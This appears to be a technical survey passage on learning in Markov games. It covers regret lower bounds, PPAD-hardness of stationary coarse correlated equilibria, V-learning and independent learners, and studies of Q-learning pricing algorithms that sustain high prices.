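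Liu, Wang and Jin found a similar barrier when the opponent draws from a short, known list of Markov policies and the learner knows the transition probabilities. Their game is built from a logical formula made of clauses such as "x₁ or x₅ or not x₇". Each variable has a state where the learner sets it to true or false. The opponent draws a clause at random, and the learner wins if its choices satisfy that clause. A Markov policy ignores the opponent's earlier moves, which would reveal the clause, so it amounts to one setting of all the variables. It can win every time only if some setting satisfies the whole formula, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. A fast, low-regret learner that plays Markov policies could solve this problem.

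### Earning the equilibrium value

These results do not rule out weaker guarantees. *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games* (Erez, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes when all players use it. Another option is to allow an arbitrary opponent but set the learner a weaker goal.

In a zero-sum Markov game, the natural lower target is the equilibrium value V*, which the learner could guarantee if it knew the game. Regret is then the sum of V* − V(μ_k, ν_k) over k. This target does not depend on what the opponent would have done in other states, so the learner no longer needs to know this.

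A learner that aims only for the equilibrium value may fail to exploit a weak opponent. Liu, Wang and Jin give the example of K games of rock-paper-scissors against someone who plays rock in the first half and paper in the second. The equilibrium value is 0, and a learner who plays each move with equal probability meets that target. Always playing paper would have won the first half and tied the second, for a total of K/2.

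Tian and colleagues achieved regret of order K^(2/3) over K episodes, measured against the equilibrium value, without seeing the opponent's moves. Halving the average regret therefore takes eight times as many episodes, compared with four at the √K rate. Their method runs a separate repeated-game algorithm in each state, using the stage payoff plus the estimated value of the next state as its payoff. It never estimates Q-values for pairs of actions, so the bound doesn't grow with the number of opponent actions. The learner can therefore treat any number of other players as one opponent. In a general-sum game, it then aims for the payoff it can guarantee if they all combine against it.

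The exponent 2/3 comes from value estimates that lag behind the opponent. *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* illustrates this with a second-step state whose loss is 0 per episode until the last K^(2/3) episodes, when it becomes 1. With a million episodes, the loss is 1 for the last 10,000. A running average of the loss never exceeds 0.01, so the estimates used at the first step total at most 100 over those episodes, while the true loss totals 10,000. Forgetting old data faster shortens the lag but makes the estimates noisier. If the learner restarts every W episodes, the lag adds about W to the regret and the noise adds about K/√W. The two balance at W = K^(2/3).

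Two 2026 papers improved on this. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) raised the target to the value of a game in which the opponent can use, in each state, only the mixed actions it actually used there. Against the rock-then-paper player, the learner would aim for 1/3 per game by playing paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third. Against an opponent who never changes, the target equals the payoff of the best reply. The learner's regret is of order √K against a fixed opponent, √(LK) against one who switches policy L times, and K^(2/3) at worst.

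The November 2026 paper on uninformed games then reduced the worst case to √K with the same target. Its algorithm keeps a list of candidate tables of state values and shifts weight between whole tables according to the learner's payoff over full episodes, which prevents the separate estimates from drifting apart. For ten states, five steps and a thousand episodes, the list can contain about 10³⁷ tables, far too many to use in practice. Finding an efficient algorithm with this rate is an open problem.

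The paper's introduction also describes low regret against the best fixed policy as an established result when the learner sees the opponent's moves. The constructions of Liu, Wang and Jin contradict this. The √K guarantees that Tian and colleagues describe for that setting bound regret relative to the equilibrium value instead.

### Opponents who react

Ordinary regret compares the learner's reward with what another policy would have earned against the same opponent policies. If the opponent reacts to the learner, another policy would have faced different opponent policies, so minimising regret can lead to the wrong behaviour.

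*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with the prisoner's dilemma, and the pasture that is always Rich also shows it. Suppose the neighbour cooperates first and then copies the farmer's previous move. A farmer who always cooperates earns 3 per round. Defecting against the same cooperative moves would have earned 4 per round, so the farmer's regret after K rounds is K. A farmer who always defects earns 4 in the first round and 2 in each later round, but has no regret, because defecting was the better reply to every move the neighbour made.

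Policy regret corrects for this by comparing what the learner earned with what a fixed policy would have earned if the learner had used it from the start and the opponent had reacted to it. The cooperating farmer then has no policy regret, and the defecting farmer has policy regret K − 2.

*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) extends this measure to Markov games. The opponent sees the learner's policy for the episode before choosing its own, so a leader-follower game is a special case. The table gives the paper's results for learners who use deterministic Markov policies.

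| What the opponent reacts to | Further assumption | Policy regret after K episodes |
|---|---|---|
| All the learner's policies so far | None | At least of order K |
| At most the last m policies | None | At least of order √((SA)^H K) |
| The last m policies (m ≥ 1) | The same reaction rule in every episode | At least of order min(K, A^(HS)) |
| The last m policies (m ≥ 1) | The same rule, with similar reactions to similar policies | At most of order √K |

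A learner cannot guarantee good performance against an opponent with unlimited memory, because it can make an irreversible mistake in the first episode. For example, the opponent might be generous forever if the learner starts with one action and harsh forever if it starts with another, and the learner cannot know in advance which action leads to which response.

A fixed reaction rule with a short memory removes that danger, but the opponent can still respond generously to exactly one policy and harshly to all the others, including those that differ from it in a single state. The learner then can't tell when it is close to the right policy and has to try A^(HS) policies one at a time. Under the last assumption, similar policies meet similar reactions, so the learner can use the response to one policy to predict the response to another. For m above 1, though, the bound also grows as the rarest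 reachable state becomes rarer.

Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, extended the √K rate to games in which the learner sees only partial signals of the state. The signals must reveal enough about the state within a few steps, and the opponent must again have a bounded memory, a fixed rule and smooth reactions. The learner keeps each policy for many episodes so that the opponent's reaction settles, and changes it early only if the data contradict the model it was based on. Waiting for the reactions to settle adds regret of order mH log K. Arora also proved that no algorithm can improve on the √K rate, even if the learner sees the state and the opponent doesn't react.

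Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues went further for repeated games by comparing the learner with strategies that may react to history and change over time. They proved that low regret against such strategies is impossible without limits on both players' memories and on how much the comparison strategy changes. Even with those limits, the learner's loss is not convex in its strategy, because changing the strategy also changes which histories occur. One of their algorithms handles this by rewriting the repeated game as a Markov game and choosing occupancy measures, in which the loss is linear. The algorithm requires opponents to change their strategies slowly.

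## Correlated equilibrium and learners who act independently

In a Markov game, an opponent who may do anything can keep a learner's regret high for an exponentially long time. In a repeated game, though, players reach a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) if they all have low regret against each other. A CCE is also easy to compute there, because the conditions that define it are linear in the probabilities of the action profiles. Markov games have several kinds of CCE, and some of them have neither advantage.

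### What PPAD-hardness means

An algorithm is usually called fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows at most like a fixed power of the problem's size. The standard evidence that a problem has no fast algorithm is NP-hardness, but that theory suits problems that may have no solution, such as satisfying a logical formula. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so the only difficulty is finding one.

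Christos Papadimitriou introduced the class PPAD in 1994 for search problems of this kind. Its model problem has a set of points, some linked by arrows into paths. Each point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, and a short program computes its neighbours. One known point has an arrow out but none in. The path from that point must end somewhere, and the task is to find the end of a path or another starting point. If each point's name has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ points, and following the path could take almost that many steps. Nobody knows a fast method that works for every such program.

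A search problem is in PPAD if a fast translation turns it into the End-of-the-Line problem. It is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD has a fast translation into it, and PPAD-complete if both are true. Several groups showed in the 2000s that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player one-shot game is PPAD-complete, so every PPAD-hard problem is at least as hard as that one. PPAD-hardness is strong evidence, but not proof, that a problem has no fast algorithm.

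### A traffic light in every state

The simplest kind of CCE in a Markov game is stationary. Whenever play reaches a state, a device draws an action profile from a distribution that depends only on that state, and tells each player its own action. A player who deviates ignores the device in every state and follows its own policy, while the others keep obeying the device. In a perfect CCE, no player gains by deviating from any starting state, whereas a non-perfect CCE requires only that no player gains on average over a given distribution of starting states. Every stationary Nash equilibrium is a perfect stationary CCE, so a perfect stationary CCE always exists.

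If we knew the continuation values, each state's auxiliary game would be a fixed payoff table, and a linear program could find a CCE of it. But the values depend on the distributions in every state that may follow, often including the current one, so the equilibrium conditions contain products of probabilities and are no longer linear.

The problem disappears if the policy may also depend on time. With γ = ½ and stage payoffs between 0 and 1, the payoffs after the tenth round are worth less than 0.002 in total at the start, so we can ignore them. We can then run value iteration back from the tenth round, using a linear program to find a CCE of each auxiliary game. The players use the policies from a different pass in each round, so value iteration doesn't have to converge.

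### Players who take turns

Correlating actions doesn't make stationary equilibria easier to find. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that computing a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even in two-player, turn-based games with a discount factor of ½.

When players take turns, every stationary CCE is a Nash equilibrium. In each state, only the mover's action affects payoffs and the next state. If the mover drew that action privately with the same probabilities, instead of getting it from the device, every player's payoff would stay the same, whether or not someone deviates. In the keep/send game, for example, the only stationary CCE is the mixed equilibrium in which Player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and Player 2 with probability 5/12. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore only had to show that stationary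 Nash equilibria are hard to find in such games.

Yujia Jin, Vidya Muthukumar and Aaron Sidford proved a similar theorem at about the same time, but their games have as many players as states. Both proofs use small groups of states that each simulate one gate of a circuit, which is easiest when each state has its own player. With only two players, different groups can assign conflicting payoffs to the same player. Daskalakis and colleagues had to rearrange the circuit to prevent this.

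Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, gave a much simpler proof for two players and a specific accuracy. If we multiply total payoffs by 1 − γ so that they lie between 0 and 1, the problem is PPAD-hard even when a player may still gain up to about 0.0006 by deviating. They also showed that the exact problem is in PPAD, so it is PPAD-complete. It follows that a two-player turn-based game with rational payoffs, transition probabilities and discount factor always has a stationary equilibrium with rational probabilities. Hansen and Nie also built three-player games whose only stationary equilibrium has irrational probabilities.

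### One player controls every transition

Every CCE in these games is a Nash equilibrium, so the hardness might come entirely from the difficulty of computing Nash equilibria. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) rules this out by studying two-player games in which one player controls every transition but both affect the payoffs. In those games, a correlating device can coordinate the players in ways they cannot manage independently.

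Such games looked promising because low regret is easy to achieve in them. The controller alone determines which states are visited, and its payoff is linear in its occupancy measure. Once the visits are fixed, the other player's payoff is linear in its own policy. Learning rules for repeated games therefore work, and the average of play is a CCE in which one random draw at the start picks a pair of stationary policies for the players to follow throughout. That draw correlates the players' actions across states and across visits to the same state. Farina and colleagues proved that it is PPAD-hard to find a CCE that instead uses a new random draw at every visit.

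The proof starts from a PPAD-complete problem called Pure-Circuit. A circuit has variables that can be 0, 1 or undecided, and the task is to assign values that satisfy every gate. NOT flips a 0 or a 1. OR gives 1 if either input is 1, and 0 if both are 0. PURIFY copies its one input to two outputs if the input is 0 or 1. If the input is undecided, at least one output must be 0 or 1. The circuit may contain loops, so we can't simply compute the values one gate after another.

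The game has one state per variable, and γ is 1/16. In each state, the controller and the matcher each choose 0 or 1. The matcher gets 1 if the two actions are equal. The controller gets 1 if the matcher plays 1, whatever its own action. If the matcher plays 1 with probability p in a state, that state's variable counts as 0 when p is at most 1/4, as 1 when p is at least 3/4, and as undecided in between.

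After multiplying by 1 − γ, the state is worth 15/16 × p to the controller, plus at most 1/16 from everything later. A variable that is 0 therefore has a state worth at most 0.297, and a variable that is 1 has a state worth at least 0.703. The controller's choice in a gate's output state compares the input with a fixed value, which it can collect by moving to a final state where play stays forever:

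| Output of | Controller plays 0 | Controller plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| NOT | moves to the input's state | gets 1/2 |
| OR | gets 21/64 ≈ 0.328 | moves to either input's state with equal chance |
| PURIFY, first output | gets 89/128 ≈ 0.695 | moves to the input's state |
| PURIFY, second output | gets 39/128 ≈ 0.305 | moves to the input's state |

For NOT, if the input is 0, its state is worth less than 1/2, so the controller prefers to play 1, and if the input is 1, the controller prefers 0. For PURIFY, any p of at most 2/3 makes the first output 0, and any p of at least 1/3 makes the second output 1. Every p meets at least one of these conditions, so at least one output is always 0 or 1.

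Two arguments turn the controller's preference into the value of the output variable. Farina and colleagues call the first the controller-forcing gadget. Suppose one action leads to a continuation value at least 1/256 higher than the other. The controller's action doesn't affect its current payoff, so nothing offsets this difference. If the controller chose the worse action with probability above 1/16, it could always choose the better one instead and gain more than

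1/16 × 1/16 × 1/256 = 1/65,536,

where the second factor is γ. In a perfect CCE with a smaller error than this, the controller must therefore play the better action with probability at least 15/16.

The copy gadget then makes the matcher copy the controller. Suppose the controller plays 1 with probability at least 15/16 but the matcher plays 1 with probability at most 3/4. However the device correlates their actions, always playing 1 would raise the matcher's chance of a match by at least 1/8 and its immediate payoff by at least 15/128. The matcher doesn't influence transitions, and later payoffs are worth at most 1/16, so it would gain at least 7/128 overall. The matcher must therefore play 1 with probability above 3/4, which makes the variable 1. The argument for 0 is the same.

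A loop shows why a stationary CCE is difficult to find. Suppose a NOT gate's output is also its input. If the state were worth clearly more than 1/2 to the controller, the controller would play 0, the matcher would copy it, and the state would be worth at most 0.297. If the state were worth clearly less than 1/2, the controller would play 1 and the state would be worth at least 0.703. In a stationary CCE, the matcher must therefore play 1 almost exactly half the time. A time-varying policy can avoid this by alternating between 0 and 1. In a large circuit with many interlocking loops, a stationary policy has to satisfy such a condition for every loop at once.

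These arguments never assume that the players draw their actions independently. Farina and colleagues give an example where, in one state, the device tells both players to play 0 with probability 4/5 and otherwise tells both to play 1, so they always match. If they drew independently with the same probabilities, they would match only 68% of the time, and the matcher would do better by always playing 0. The CCE therefore does not become a Nash equilibrium when the players draw independently.

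### Which hardness results depend on a conjecture

For perfect CCEs, the hardness results for turn-taking players and for a single controller hold at a fixed accuracy without any further conjecture. Non-perfect CCEs are harder to handle because a player's gains from deviating in some states can be canceled by losses in others. In the game above, the device could offset a failure to copy in one state with perfect matching in others. Farina and colleagues prevent this by giving the controller a small bonus whenever the actions differ, so that if correlation is masking a failure, the controller gains by drawing its action independently.

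Even so, an average over starting states allows a few gates to fail. Yakov Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Aviad Rubinstein conjectured in 2016 that it is PPAD-hard even to satisfy all but some small constant fraction of the gates. If this conjecture, known as PCP for PPAD, is true, non-perfect CCEs are also hard to find at a fixed accuracy, both when players take turns and when one player controls the transitions. Farina and colleagues still treated the conjecture as unproved in July 2026.

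Without the conjecture, the theorem covers only errors that shrink as the game grows. The error can be at most a constant divided by the number of states when players take turns, and at most another constant divided by the square of the number of states when there is a single controller. The constant for a single controller is about 10⁻⁷, so with 100 states the theorem covers only errors below about 10⁻¹¹ in that case.

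### V-learning

Time-varying and history-dependent CCEs are easy to compute when the game is known. Players who don't know the game also have to explore it, which is hard because the number of action profiles grows exponentially with the number of players. Twenty players with two actions each have over a million profiles in every state.

V-learning, which three groups developed independently in 2021, avoids this. Like the method of Tian and colleagues, it runs a repeated-game algorithm in each state, using estimated values of the next state, so no player needs a table of action profiles. The players need on the order of 1/ε² episodes to reach an error of ε, multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of steps, the number of states and the largest number of actions any one player has.

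*Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) describes V-learning as having two phases. In the first, the players act independently for K episodes. In the second, they turn the record of those episodes into a CCE. To play it, they draw one of the K episodes at random. At each step, they pick an earlier episode that visited the current state at that step, switch to it, and act as they did then. They have to move to earlier episodes because each value estimate in the record depends on play from episodes before it.

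Everyone has to pick the same episode, which requires shared random bits. Suppose that, while two drivers were learning, the first went and the second stopped in half the episodes, and they did the reverse in the other half. If they draw the same episode, one goes while the other stops, as with the traffic light, but if each draws its own, they both go and crash a quarter of the time. The policy also depends on history, since the episode they pick at one step limits which ones they can pick later.

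The SPoCMAR algorithm of Daskalakis and colleagues produces a CCE that depends only on the state and the time. The players learn the last step first, then hold the result fixed while they learn the step before, and so on. To get data at a step, they repeat earlier policies that are known to reach the states they need. The algorithm treats rarely reached states as if they gave the maximum reward, which draws the players towards them. Each pass adds newly reached states, until a pass finds no more.

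Learning in this order removes the need to go back in time, but it needs more data. The bound on the number of episodes is of order H¹⁰S³A/ε³, where H is the number of steps, S the number of states, A the largest number of actions of any player and ε the error. Halving the error multiplies the bound by eight, compared with four for V-learning, and doubling the number of steps multiplies it by about a thousand. The players also need shared random bits during and after learning.

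### Low regret for every player

V-learning's first phase needs no shared bits, and the V-learning paper left open whether every player has low regret during it. If they did, the average of play would already be a CCE, and the second phase would be unnecessary. Foster and colleagues proved that this low regret cannot hold in general, assuming PPAD-hard problems have no fast solutions. Under that assumption, no fast algorithm can guarantee each player low regret, even in two-player games, when the players choose Markov policies independently in each episode and regret allows deviations to history-dependent policies. This holds even if the algorithm has the full description of the game and controls both players.

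The proof replaces learning with a simpler task, finding a sparse CCE. Suppose the players use the profiles σ₁ to σ_T in T episodes, randomising independently in each. If every player has low regret, then drawing one of the T profiles at random and following it for an episode is an approximate CCE. Foster and colleagues call this CCE sparse if T is not too large. They showed that anyone who can quickly find a sparse CCE can also quickly find a Nash equilibrium of any one-shot game.

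A two-player one-shot game becomes a Markov game when the players repeat it for H rounds and a state records their last actions. Suppose T profiles form a CCE of this longer game. One player could deviate by watching the other's actions and working out which profile is in use. The player first gives all T profiles equal weight, after each round raises the weights of those that made the observed action likely, and then plays a best response to the action probabilities that the weighted profiles predict.

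The total error of these predictions, measured in a suitable way, is at most the logarithm of T, regardless of the episode's length. With a million profiles and 10,000 rounds, the predicted probabilities are off by less than 0.03 on average. If no profile were close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game in any state or round, at least one player could gain by exploiting this, so the profiles could not form a CCE. Some profile must therefore prescribe an approximate Nash equilibrium in some state and round, and checking every combination of profile, state and round finds it.

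Rock-paper-scissors shows why T matters. Suppose two players draw one of ten fixed schedules, each listing both players' moves for 100 rounds. After a few rounds, a player can usually tell which schedule is in use and win all the remaining rounds. If a shared device instead drew the moves afresh in each round, earlier rounds would not help a player predict later ones, but this amounts to a mixture of 9¹⁰⁰ schedules. V-learning's final policy falls outside the theorem for the same reason, since writing it as a mixture of independent profiles may take as many as K^(KHS+1) of them. With 1,000 episodes, five steps and ten states, that bound is 10^150,003.

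The theorem is asymptotic, and its constants are loose. Let n be the largest of the number of states, actions per player, steps, and bits needed to write any payoff or probability. The proof covers mixtures of fewer than exp(ε²√n/32) profiles. When the error ε is 0.1, that is at most 22 profiles, even when n is 100 million.

### Punishments and many players

If the profiles may depend on history, the argument has to change. The other player could notice the deviation and punish it, as in a grim trigger strategy, and the threat of punishment could sustain profiles that are far from any Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game.

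Foster and colleagues dealt with this by adding a third player, called the kibitzer. In each round, the kibitzer names one of the other two players and an alternative action. It receives whatever the named player would have gained by switching to that action, and the named player loses the same amount. The kibitzer can always avoid losing on average, so the others cannot punish it. It gains whenever their play is not close to a Nash equilibrium. Achieving low regret independently is therefore hard with three players, even if their policies use history, provided that no fast randomised algorithm solves every problem in PPAD.

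The two-player case with history-dependent policies was still open in 2023. The same proof is unlikely to work there, because Littman and Peter Stone showed in 2005 that Nash equilibria of two-player repeated games are easy to compute when players can use threats.

Foster and colleagues' lower bound for many players requires no assumption about PPAD. Suppose the algorithm doesn't know the game but can make queries. Each query names a state, a step and an action for every player, and returns all the payoffs and transition probabilities. With m players, any algorithm that gives everyone low regret needs 2^Ω(m) queries, a number exponential in m, unless it uses exponentially many profiles. This holds even though the numbers of states, steps and actions per player grow only polynomially in m. In a repeated game, each player can keep its regret to order √(nT) after T rounds with n actions, regardless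 of the number of other players.

Shared random bits remove the obstacle. Over T episodes, the players can run V-learning for the first T^(2/3) episodes and play the resulting coarse correlated equilibrium in the rest. Their regret is then of order T^(2/3). With a million episodes, they would use the first 10,000 for learning.

### Deviations without memory

The positive result of Erez and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because they measure regret only against deviations to Markov policies. This regret weights a mistake in a state by how often the comparison policy would have reached that state. The weights depend on the other players' policies, which the learner doesn't know. But if every player changes policy slowly, the weights also change slowly, and a learning rule that adapts well can keep the weighted regret small.

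Erez and colleagues bound swap regret, which compares a player's policy with one that can replace each action the player chose with another. Low swap regret leads to a correlated equilibrium, which is stricter than a CCE. When players see their exact Q-values after each episode, averaged over the others' actions, each player's swap regret over T episodes is of order T^(3/4). When they see only their own payoffs, and every policy reaches every state often enough, it is of order T^(8/9). Halving the average regret takes 16 times as many episodes in the first case and 512 times as many in the second.

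Restricting players to Markov deviations can make a large difference, as a small example by Foster and colleagues shows. The game has one state and two rounds. The opponent plays 1 or 2 at random in the first round and repeats that action in the second. The player earns ½ in the first round if the opponent plays 1, and ½ in the second if it matches the opponent. Every Markov policy earns ½ on average, because it can match the opponent only by chance. A player who remembers the first payoff knows what the opponent will do next and earns ¾ on average. Memory also helps against opponents who switch between Markov policies, so a mixture of such policies can look like an equilibrium when only Markov deviations are considered, yet be easy for a player with memory to exploit.

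### Independent learners under discounting

Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, allowed history-dependent deviations and accepted a slower rate. They describe Erez and colleagues' guarantee as limited to players who don't affect each other's transitions, but that limit applies only to a separate, much lower regret bound of order log T.

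In their algorithm, players learn more slowly at the early steps of an episode than at the late ones. A change of policy at an early step changes which histories reach all later steps, so slow learning there keeps the later problems stable. After T episodes of H steps, the average of play is a CCE up to an error of order T^(−3/(3H+1)). The exponent shrinks quickly as episodes get longer:

| Steps per episode | Error after T episodes | Episodes needed to halve the error |
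|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(−3/4) | 2.5 times as many |
| 5 | T^(−3/16) | 40 times as many |
| 10 | T^(−3/31) | 1,300 times as many |
| 20 | T^(−3/61) | 1.3 million times as many |

The algorithm therefore needs exponentially many profiles in H, which is consistent with the hardness of sparse CCEs. The rate assumes exact Q-values. If players see only their own payoffs, the number of episodes is still exponential in H, and the result also assumes that play reaches every state with at least a fixed probability whenever all players explore a little.

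Discounting helps because the players need to learn only the first few rounds and can act at random afterwards. For an error of 0.1, they need to learn six rounds at γ = 0.5 and 51 at γ = 0.9. For a fixed γ, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so the number of episodes is about 1/ε raised to a power of order log(1/ε). This growth is quasi-polynomial, meaning that it is faster than any fixed power of 1/ε but much slower than exponential. Patient players would still need too many episodes to be practical. Even if the constant in the bound were 1, an error of 0.1 would take about 170 million episodes at γ = 0.5 and more than 10⁶⁶ at γ = 0.9.

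Yorulmaz and colleagues also proved a conditional lower bound. If finding the end of a path takes exponential time in the size of the program that describes the paths, then for every fixed γ, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a sparse CCE of Markov policies whose error shrinks as some fixed inverse power of the size of the game. This assumption is stronger than the belief that PPAD has no fast algorithms. Under it, any algorithm faster than theirs would still take superpolynomial time at this accuracy, if it outputs mixtures of polynomially many profiles.

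Farina and colleagues left open whether independent learners who use stationary policies in a discounted game can have low regret against other stationary policies.

The table summarizes known results on approximate equilibria in general-sum games. In the last two rows, "few" means that the number of profiles grows at most polynomially with the size of the game.

| Type of CCE | Computing it in a known game | Learning it from play |
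|---|---|---|
| Stationary | PPAD-hard with two players, even if they take turns or one controls all transitions | At least as hard |
| Markov but time-varying | Fast, by working backwards | Fast with SPoCMAR, using shared random bits during learning and play |
| History-dependent | Fast | Fast with V-learning, using shared random bits only to play the result |
| Mixture of few independent policies, history-dependent deviations | PPAD-hard with two players and Markov policies; hard with three players and any policies | Exponentially many queries in the number of players; quasi-polynomial number of episodes for fixed γ if the mixture may be larger and play reaches every state |
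| Mixture of few independent policies, Markov deviations only | Fast | Fast without shared random bits if play reaches every state |

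## Pricing algorithms with memory: a repeated game that becomes a Markov game

A player in a repeated game who reacts to the last few rounds is using a stationary policy in a larger game. For example, the farmers on the pasture that is always Rich, with payoffs of 3, 4, 1 and 2, might each remember only the previous round. That round has four possible outcomes, because each farmer either cooperated or defected. If we treat the remembered outcome as the state, the farmers are playing a Markov game with four states, plus a starting state with nothing to remember. The payoff table is the same in every state, and the farmers' actions in each round become the next state.

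Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, give the general version. The state is the record of the last L public signals, and the newest signal replaces the oldest each round. They prove that a profile of policies with this memory is an approximate equilibrium of the repeated game after every record exactly when it is an approximate stationary equilibrium of the Markov game. By Blackwell's theorem, a player who deviates would gain nothing from a longer memory, because the other players' behaviour depends only on the record.

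### What memory does to the repeated game

With one round of memory, the grim trigger becomes a stationary policy that cooperates if the record shows that both farmers cooperated and defects otherwise. The only difference from the original is that cooperation would restart if both farmers ever cooperated in the same round. One farmer's Q-values, shown in the table for γ = 0.8, are the same in every state.

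| Own action, other's action | Stage payoff | Q-value if both use the grim trigger | Q-value if both always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 15 | 11 |
| cooperate, defect | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| defect, cooperate | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| defect, defect | 2 | 10 | 10 |

The middle column of Q-values is the same as the one for the pasture that turns Poor, when both farmers cooperate in it. A remembered defection has the same effect here as a ruined pasture had there. If both farmers always defect, the record doesn't affect what anyone does, and defecting dominates again.

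The contrast between repeated games and Markov games therefore depends on what the players may remember. Without memory, every round adds the same constant to the payoff table. With one round of memory, joint cooperation is worth from 11 to 15 for these two pairs of policies, and a farmer has to learn its value while the neighbour is also learning. The guarantees for fictitious play and regret in repeated games are based on comparing fixed actions in a fixed table, so they don't cover how well players learn to use memory.

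Memory also adds equilibria. Always defecting and the grim trigger are both stationary equilibria of the game with a record, and versions of the folk theorem hold for players with bounded memory. This variety would disappear under Maskin and Tirole's definition, which ignores any history that has no effect on payoffs. The number of policies also grows very fast with memory. Ignoring the opening rounds, a farmer has 16 deterministic policies with one round of memory and 65,536 with two.

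### Firms that learn to price

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated learners of this kind. Two firms sell similar products and set their prices at the same time in every round. Each chooses from 15 prices, which range from just below the competitive price of about 1.47 (the Nash equilibrium of a single round) to just above the monopoly price of about 1.93, which maximises their joint profit. The state is the pair of prices from the previous round, so there are 225 states.

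Each firm runs ordinary Q-learning with γ = 0.95 and doesn't know the demand function. It keeps an estimate for each of its own prices in each state, 3,375 in all, and each update moves one estimate 15% of the way towards its new target. It picks prices at random at first, then does so less and less often. In the main experiment, it still picks at random about 2% of the time after a million rounds.

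Nothing guarantees that such learners settle, but nearly all of them did. The researchers stopped a session once neither firm's best price in any state had changed for 100,000 rounds. Reaching that point typically took several hundred thousand rounds or more.

They measured success by the profit gain, which is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. In this market a firm earns about 0.22 per round at the competitive price and 0.34 at the monopoly price. The average gain over 1,000 sessions was 85%, or about 0.32 per round. The average stayed between 70% and 90% when they varied how fast the firms learned and how much they explored. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

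High prices alone do not show that the firms have learned to use the record, so Calvano and colleagues forced one firm to cut its price for a single round after learning had finished. When both firms had been charging 1.78, the rival responded with a price of about 1.54, whatever the size of the cut. Prices typically returned to their earlier level within five to seven rounds. The cut reduced the forced firm's discounted profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

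No session produced a grim trigger. Firms that experiment eventually undercut each other by accident, and a grim trigger would then keep their prices low from then on. The learned policies recover from such accidents, much as win-stay, lose-shift does in the evolutionary simulations.

Two further checks suggested that the record mattered. Without memory, the profit gain was only slightly above what the coarse price grid alone produces. With γ at 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the firms had learned to collude in the economists' sense, keeping prices high by rewarding restraint and punishing price cuts.

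### Is it punishment?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of firms in the same market and found the same response to a forced price cut. They then forced one firm to raise its price to the monopoly level, and in 960 of the pairs the rival cut its own price, just as it had after an undercut. Epivent and Lambin had already found that price rises also set off price wars.

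This result doesn't rule out punishment, because a rule that punishes any departure from agreed prices could react to a price rise. But the return to high prices is weaker evidence than it looks. In 914 of the pairs, play led to the same long-run prices from all 225 states, so it would have returned to them after any disturbance.

The most damaging test measures the incentive to deviate. Once a rival stops learning, it is a stationary opponent, so a computer can find the best reply exactly. A single-round undercut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, in line with the original finding. But the best reply, which may deviate over many rounds, earned 17.5% more than the learned policy on average.

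These two numbers are compatible. The absence of profitable single deviations rules out profitable longer ones only if it holds in every state, including states that normal play never reaches. The price-cut test starts from the long-run prices, and Calvano and colleagues found that their firms very rarely played a subgame-perfect equilibrium. A firm can make an unprofitable cut to reach a state where its rival responds badly, then exploit that response.

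The audit is harder to reconcile with another of the 2020 results. Calvano and colleagues found that in about half their sessions, each firm's behaviour at the long-run prices was already a best reply. In all but one of the audit's 1,024 pairs, at least one firm could gain by deviating. Differences in training may account for some of the gap, since the audit ran for a fixed two million rounds and restarted play every 10,000.

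The firms also learn conventions specific to their partner, so an outsider with one round of memory would meet a different convention in every market. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained firms with strangers and let them continue learning, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired strangers with learning switched off, and the price premium over the competitive level fell by 80%.

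### High prices without memory

Some learners charge high prices even though they have no memory and so cannot punish rivals. Economists call this spurious collusion. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) lists conditions that encourage it: firms explore little, update only the estimate for the price they actually charged, and often charge the same price. If two firms tend to change prices together, each earns good profits when it charges a high price and poor ones when it charges a low price, and never learns what it would have earned by undercutting the other.

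High prices of this kind should not last. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proves that for a broad family of memoryless learners, including Q-learning, only competitive play survives in the long run if the learners explore enough. But a record of past prices makes high prices an equilibrium, so more learning need not undo them.

How high prices arise matters for competition law, because a remedy that breaks up pairs of algorithms helps only if the high prices depend on the pairing. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), however, counts any price above the competitive level as algorithmic collusion, and quotes the argument that high prices hurt consumers however the firms arrived at them.

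### Speed and real markets

Q-learning takes too long to explain collusion in real markets. If firms change prices once an hour, a million rounds take 114 years. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) replaces Q-learning with an actor-critic method that lets firms choose any price in a range. The method uses neural networks, so what a firm learns about one price also changes its estimates for nearby prices. These firms could reach high prices within 50,000 rounds, or about six years of hourly changes. In 36% of simulations, the rival's response made a one-round deviation unprofitable. This test again covers only single deviations from the long-run prices, so a longer deviation might still be profitable.

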